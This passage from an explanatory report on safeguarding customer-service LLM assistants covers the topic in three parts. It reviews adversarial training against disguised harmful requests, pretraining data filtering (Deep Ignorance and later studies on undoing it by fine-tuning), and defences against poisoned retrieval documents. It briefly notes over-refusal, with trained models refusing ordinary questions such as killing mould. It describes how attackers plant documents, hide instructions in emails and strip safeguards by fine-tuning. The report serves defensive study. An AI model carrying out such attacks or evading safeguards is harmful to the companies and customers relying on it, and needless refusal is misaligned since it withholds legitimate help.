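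A low average success rate can hide a serious weakness, though. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tested five attacks against the model trained on a mixture. The average success rate was only 17%, but one attack succeeded 77% of the time, and an attacker would use that one.

Some tests on "unseen" prompts use new requests but disguise them in the same way as the training examples. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training on 100 harmful requests paired with disguised versions, then testing on 100 new requests in the same format. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that similar training, with disguises made from fixed templates, cut attack success on new requests from 62.6% to 0% for Qwen3-8B. These results show that a model can recognise a familiar trick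 in a new request. They are much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who keeps inventing new tricks, as Nasr and colleagues did when they defeated most of the 12 defences they attacked.

In the experiments on Llama 3 8B, training on a mixture of attacks also led to more needless refusals, lowering the XSTest score by almost a third. A customer who asks the company's assistant how to kill mould on a tent might get a refusal because the question contains the word "kill". AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests, let through 98.5% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 ordinary questions a day would turn away about 150 of them.

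These tests also concern requests for harmful content. An email instruction telling the assistant to approve a refund is not obviously harmful, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests may not refuse it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A prompt can't make a model recall a fact that it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model by filtering its training data. They measured the effect with questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

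The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first looked for terms on a blocklist, which an LLM had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 8.4% of pretraining documents contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version removed all such documents throughout training. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

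On questions without multiple-choice options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted adversarial prompts fairly well. They withstood one automated attack better than models protected by circuit breaking, a later training step that disrupts how the model processes dangerous material internally. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the prompt contained a series of example questions and answers.

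The filter's main advantage was that it was hard to undo. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, which often removes safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filter's protection.

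The protection from filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of an LLM and gave the models each question with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models then answered well. A model that can search the web could find the missing information in the same way. Adding circuit breaking prevented the filtered models from using the supplied text to answer well, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

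Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack with adversarial prompts. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a model needs no such knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

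### How durable is this protection?

Studies from 2026 consistently find that filtering reduces a model's knowledge, but they differ on how hard that knowledge is to restore. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid individual medical words and phrases rather than discarding whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one 30th. The effect grew with model size, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tendency in models of proteins.

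Filtering also affected how well the models learned to refuse. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one built from text with medical words hidden refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The one built from data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that fine-tuning could quickly undo document filtering. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The researchers then tried adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Restoring its performance then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as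 many. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

Even 2.09 million tokens is far below the 300 million in the 2025 study, but Glarou and Jaggi measured how well much smaller models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about a narrower subject.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the 2025 result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) by fine-tuning the same 6.9-billion-parameter models. They first rewrote some of the filtered model's parameters in an equivalent form that left its answers unchanged. After 293 training updates, the rewritten model reached 69.3% accuracy on the questions it was training on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the original filtered model. A similar change to the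 unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance came from the form of the parameters, not from the missing knowledge. Their results cast serious doubt on missing knowledge as the cause, but don't rule it out. On questions kept out of training, the altered filtered model scored 54.0%, below the unfiltered model's 60.0%, although the difference is uncertain with only three runs of each. The experiment was also much shorter than the original 10,000-step test. It does show that a developer can't infer how long a safeguard will last just from what the training data left out.

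The company could download a filtered model, but suppliers' descriptions may not help it judge how well the filter works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal details from the pretraining data, and mentions plans to add filters for individual harms later. Its account of the filters includes no test results. In any case, many attacks on a customer assistant, such as getting it to write an email that promises a refund, require no dangerous knowledge.

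### Controlling the documents a model retrieves

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt, giving attackers another way to influence the model's input. *TRIS* (2026) cites an experiment in which as few as five planted documents in a large collection could force a false answer, even when the model had learned the right one in training. Sometimes a single document is enough. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), planted documents can enter through public wikis, shared company files or material imported from other firms, and the attacker needs no access to the model.

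The most direct control is an allow-list, which limits retrieval to approved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that uses one to answer questions about building rules. The system excludes any document whose hash is not on the list. The allow-list was the most effective defence tested and completely stopped attacks through the text of planted documents.

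Some attacks still succeeded because the allow-list blocked the planted documents but not the descriptions the system had extracted from them during indexing. A company should therefore check a document before any software indexes or summarises it. The list also can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine change to the rules, so someone has to review each addition.

Trust scores for sources are more flexible, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that an honest new source has no record to support it, while a trusted source that an attacker has taken over keeps its good score until enough evidence builds up. Mistakes can also reinforce themselves if the system updates the scores using its own filter's decisions, because each wrongly rejected document from an honest source lowers that source's score and makes the next rejection more likely.

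Checking content can help when an attacker has added documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes checks when a document enters the collection, when the system retrieves it and when the model writes its answer. Together, these checks reduced attack success from 79% to 1% on 100 questions. However, the attacker did not adapt to the checks. The last two also recover the right answer only if planted documents are a minority of those retrieved, so if the assistant reads five documents for each question, three planted ones could defeat them.

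Strict filtering can also remove information the assistant needs. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports that one defence, TrustRAG, discarded 91% of the retrieved documents in a test where the model had to rely on them. With no attack under way, accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Detecting a bad document may not be enough, because *Cordon-MAS* (2026) reports that a system can identify poisoned evidence and still act on it. Its proposed remedy lets only one component read the original documents. The component that writes the answer receives only claims that have passed checks against other sources.

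These experiments provide little evidence about write permissions, which determine who can add or change documents. The attacker in *ShieldRAG* (2026), for example, can already add documents to the collection. Such a test measures the damage after permissions have failed, but not how often they fail. Restricting access should still help, because an outsider who can't add a document has to deceive or recruit someone who can.

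The company could keep its returns policy and product manuals in a collection that only a few employees can edit, with a second person approving each change. It could store customer emails separately and never use them as evidence about company policy. Customers could then no longer plant a false returns policy by email. But the assistant still has to read the email it is answering, so an allow-list can't keep out instructions hidden in that email.
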